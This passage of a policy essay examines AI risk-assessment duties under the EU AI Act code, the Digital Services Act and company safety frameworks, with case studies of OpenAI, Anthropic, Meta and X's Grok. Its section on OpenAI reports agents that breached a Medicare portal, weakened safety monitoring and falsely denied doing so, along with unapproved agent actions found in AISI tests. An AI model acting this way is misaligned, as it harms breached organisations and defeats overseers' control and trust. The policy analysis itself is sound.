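AI has no equivalent. Coglianese and Crum suggest a mandatory central system for reporting AI incidents, and cite an existing voluntary database as evidence that it is feasible. Such a system would help with harms that people notice, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, but would miss most hiring bias, because rejected applicants cannot see it. Requiring each integrator to publish the results of a standard test with matched applications for every version of its product would be a closer equivalent.

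The last advantage is that an inspector can take a sample of juice and count the bacteria. Judging from a file whether a company assessed its risks properly may be much harder. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that what counts as "good management" is ambiguous. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a study of pipelines and offshore oil, found that the best type of rule depends on the problem, the industry and the regulator's capacity. Regulators usually combine management duties with specific rules, according to the study, and need to be able to audit companies and inspect sites.

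The pipeline industry also shows that small organizations are likely to struggle with management duties. When the US pipeline regulator extended its management duties to local gas networks, hundreds of small utilities had to comply. Many complained that they had too few engineers to design their own systems and would rather have specific instructions. Large companies tended to prefer the flexibility. A small employer that uses an AI hiring assistant is in a similar position to those utilities, and might do more good by following a simple rule, such as deleting names before the model reads an application, than by writing its own assessment.

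## What has happened where the assessing firm controls the design

OpenAI and Anthropic train their own models, and Elon Musk controls both the social media platform X and xAI, which built the Grok chatbot that X offers its users. These companies cannot say they had no way to change the model, as an employer that keeps using a biased hiring assistant often can. If one of them has a duty to assess its system and the harm happens anyway, the company must have skipped the assessment, missed the hazard, had too little reason to act, or expected nobody to check.

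These companies also have far more money and expertise than a typical employer, so success at Anthropic would be little evidence that a firm hiring ten people a year could succeed too. But if rich companies with full control over the design still fail, duties on small deployers look less promising.

### The EU's code for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, but does not prescribe a method. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, provides one in its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign still has the same legal duties and must show the AI Office in some other way that it meets them.

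A developer that signs the code starts by writing a framework for how it will judge its models. It then identifies each model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer must also look for others, and the code's list of possibilities includes discrimination and non-consensual intimate images. But these other risks count only if they meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, so a developer could leave out the name effect.

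To analyse a risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen, gathers outside evidence such as research and incident records, and tests the model. It then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the developer next defines tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and the safeguards each tier needs. Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a dangerous tier at solving 50% of a set of virus-engineering problems. Tests are imprecise, so the code requires a safety margin, and the developer might apply that tier's safeguards once a model solves 40%. If the risk remains unacceptable, the developer must not release the model, or must restrict or withdraw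 it.

The safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking dangerous outputs and giving access only to trusted customers at first. The developer must also protect the model against theft. It gives the AI Office a report on its tests, their results and its reasons for releasing the model. After release it must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents, within two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

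The decision about acceptable risk is the weak point, because the developer chooses its own risk tiers, much as an integrator chooses its own thresholds under Article 9. But the AI Office sees the developer's reasoning and can challenge it, while an integrator's reasoning may stay in its own files.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code may affect products outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that developers can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for the EU. The counterargument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Keeping a separate model for each market is expensive, so the code could set a worldwide minimum safety standard for the companies that signed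 it.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models itself, ordering changes and fining developers. Outsiders cannot easily judge how firmly it uses these powers, because developers send their full reports to the office and publish at most a summary. The office has also had these powers for only four months, and investigations of this kind can take years. In January 2026 the Commission was still investigating X's recommendation algorithms in a case it had opened in December 2023 under a different law.

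### How far companies follow their own frameworks

Many companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most risk management is still voluntary. California has since required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have reached 52%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said at what level of capability it would pause development.

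Those scores measure documents, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked at conduct instead, checking what 16 companies had publicly disclosed against eight promises made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, but this is a poor measure of security, since companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their models.

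There is less evidence about whether the frameworks reduce harm. The best sign that they do is still the extra safeguards against biological weapons that several developers added to their models in 2025, after finding a possible hazard that they could address themselves. But nobody knows whether the safeguards prevented an attack, or whether the companies would have added them without a framework. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature" and points to "significant evidence gaps".

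### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

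Publishing the cases seems to have been largely voluntary. It is useful because other developers can test their own agents for the same behaviour and regulators can see what kinds of failure occur. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two other cases that OpenAI published, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

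Voluntary disclosure also lets the company choose when to disclose. A three-month delay matters much more to the organisation whose portal has been breached than to a researcher collecting examples, because the organisation may need to close the security gap and check what the agent accessed.

The main AI laws may not have made OpenAI warn Australia sooner. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The breach might have counted as a serious cybersecurity incident under the EU's code, but OpenAI would then have reported it to the AI Office. Neither set of rules clearly requires a developer to tell a victim in another country, although other laws or contracts might.

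Most of the 19 cases might not need reporting. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues (2026) that found that neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act requires companies to report near misses. Neither law has a way to count related incidents together when each is too small to report. If an agent slipped past its restrictions 19 times without doing serious harm, a regulator might receive no report, even though the pattern would be an important warning.

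Other organisations besides OpenAI also found such behaviour. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts in July 2026 of agents taking unapproved action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs, separate from OpenAI's 19 cases. These were failures of containment as well as of the models. Testers decide what an agent can reach, so they have some control even over a model that someone else built.

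### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably its models do what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

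No law required any of this. It shows that a company that controls its model can stop and fix a problem before training, the earliest and often cheapest point to do so. Integrators and employers can't do that.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), however, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of a 42-day delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped training.

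The forecast doesn't measure what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If better security prevents someone from stealing the next model, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. But outsiders have no measure of that benefit yet. Anthropic's risk management can also make only its own model safer, and several companies are developing the technology, so Anthropic cannot control the total risk.

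The incentive problem that Saeri and colleagues describe applies here too, because a developer that waits alone may lose customers. A legal duty to wait could solve this if it applied to every developer, but a duty only to assess would not change the incentive.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

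OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Placing evaluators inside the company with the right to publish goes further than most of the outside checks in AI law. A New York bias auditor usually has to trust the data a client provides, whereas an evaluator inside the company can ask staff what they tested and what they left out. Evaluators may also see a problem while the company can still change the model. Because they can publish, a company that ignores a serious finding may have to explain itself in public.

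But the comparison with banks overstates the evaluators' independence and power. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and the company could presumably end or narrow that agreement. Neither company has given evaluators the power to stop a release, and an agreed scope can exclude subjects that are awkward for the company.

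Both arrangements are only weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether they make the companies change models they would otherwise have released. Convincing evidence would be a company postponing a planned release after a report criticised it. Illinois's mandatory audits, which start in 2028, should show how reviews required by law compare with reviews that companies invite.

### What large platforms must assess

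The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a longer record. Since 2023 it has required online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their own services every year for systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. The platforms must take reasonable and effective measures against these risks, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. In August 2026 the Commission extended these rules to ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, bringing the number of companies covered to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. OpenAI therefore now has assessment duties for both its models and ChatGPT.

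The reports do make companies consider new hazards. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that Google had added risks from people using AI when thinking about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and that Snapchat had added the recruitment of children into crime. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not show whether the companies are keeping their users safe.

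An auditor can disagree with a company without changing what the company does. Pornhub refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten their privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

Two recent preliminary findings by the Commission describe different ways an assessment can fail. The companies can still respond before the Commission decides. In November 2026, the Commission found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its "For You" feed draws people into long runs of similar videos. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that these videos could be about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok designs the feed and decides what data to collect about it, so it could study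 the effect better than anyone else.

Meta's case is more troubling because Meta had identified the problem. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which people in the EU have seen billions of times. Some use AI-generated images of public figures who seem to have grown rich from an investment. Meta included the risk in its first four annual assessments, but the risk remained largely unchanged. The Commission believes that Meta did not study the scammers' known methods or take adequate measures, such as detecting fake accounts that post many scam advertisements.

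If the Commission is right, Meta did an assessment every year, named the hazard and controlled the system, but still did not do enough. The most likely explanation seems to be that it had too little reason to act, which is the fourth condition. Scammers pay for advertisements, and checking every advertiser costs money. The DSA can change that incentive because it lets the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But Meta had completed four assessments before the Commission reached even a preliminary finding, so a fine was a distant threat.

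Public scrutiny could add pressure sooner, but the Commission has not always helped. It received X's first risk assessment in September 2023, and someone later asked to see it. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman regrets Commission’s handling of access request for X’s assessment* (2026) criticises the Commission for refusing to consider which parts it could release. The Commission argued that it could not judge which information was commercially sensitive. The Ombudswoman replied that EU law requires it to make that judgement, and found maladministration.

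### The assessment X owed before it released Grok's features

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which then spread on the platform. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the Paris non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and found that more than half showed people in "minimal attire" and 2% showed people who appeared to be minors.

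In addition to an annual report, the DSA requires platforms such as X to assess a new feature before releasing it if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (26 January 2026) announced an investigation into whether X assessed Grok before releasing it and sent the Commission the report. The investigation also covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental health.

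According to Jones (2026), in *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot*, a senior Commission official told reporters there were grounds to believe X had not carried out the assessment. The Commission has not yet ruled on this. Vergnolle described the investigation as still undecided on 3 December 2026. The EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools was taking effect that week.

This hazard would have been much easier to detect than the name effect. Kapoor reports that prompts as simple as "remove her clothes" worked, so a tester could have found the problem in minutes by trying one on a photo of a consenting colleague. Models are generally hard to test before anyone knows their uses, but that explains little here, because X knew what the feature did and who would use it.

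Vergnolle found that three of X's annual reports never assessed Grok as a risk. In one, X acknowledged that child sexual abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item", on the grounds that the company had the risk under control. The reports' approach to protecting minors was mainly to check ages and limit children's access to the platform, which left out children who had never used X but whose photos someone else uploaded.

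Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that each version of Grok was either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. X might argue that Grok is a separate service. That argument matters beyond X, because a company that can choose what its assessment covers can leave out its most dangerous feature and still file a report that looks complete. New York employers had similar freedom when they decided they had no covered tool, though under a much vaguer test.

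The 2026 report shows some improvement. Scott and Jahangir found that it acknowledges that AI can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But it mostly treats the risk as coming from images made elsewhere, even though the Commission was already investigating images made with Grok.

### What changed Grok

X and xAI restricted the features within days once the images had become a scandal:

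| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | xAI limits image generation and editing to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, followed by Malaysia |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | California announces an investigation; X announces new restrictions on images of real people |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens its investigation |
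| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation to illegal content and complaints |
| 3 December | The European Commission's case is still open |

The first restriction, a payment requirement, followed widespread condemnation. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Requiring payment made anonymous misuse harder, but subscribers could still make the same images.

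The restrictions of 14 January went further. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, though Jones notes that it did not name the countries. The Commission welcomed the changes but did not think they removed all the risks.

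The speed of these changes suggests that X and xAI could have restricted the features before release. Publicity, blocked access and the threat of investigation seem to have prompted the changes when the duty to assess had not. The duty may still have contributed, because criticism from a regulator that can impose large fines is harder to ignore. The case of San José's street cameras was similar, but there the assessment had at least recorded residents' objections before the newspaper did.

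The changes did not fully solve the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said the people shown had not consented. The article does not date the tests, so Grok may behave differently now.

The British investigation is a clearer example of a regulator getting the product changed. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that Ofcom used its formal powers to gather evidence and found that some users who had not proved their age could still reach pornography on X. X changed its systems immediately after Ofcom told it. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom has not decided whether X broke the law. But the example meets the last three conditions, because Ofcom told a company that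 could fix the problem, had a reason to and knew that someone was checking.

Ofcom has less power over the model. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). X therefore has to answer for a feature built on xAI's model, but Ofcom cannot pursue xAI in the same case. This matters less than it would for an ordinary deployer, because Musk controls both companies and X can get changes that an employer could not. If an unrelated platform had licensed the same model, Ofcom could have made the platform block the feature but could not have made the developer fix the model.

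The EU's new ban covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The argument about what X's reports had to cover should matter less now, because the law no longer depends on a company first deciding that its own feature is a risk. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. The ban will also need enforcement, but a regulator can test for a breach by giving the system a photo and a prompt, which is much simpler than judging whether an assessment was good enough.
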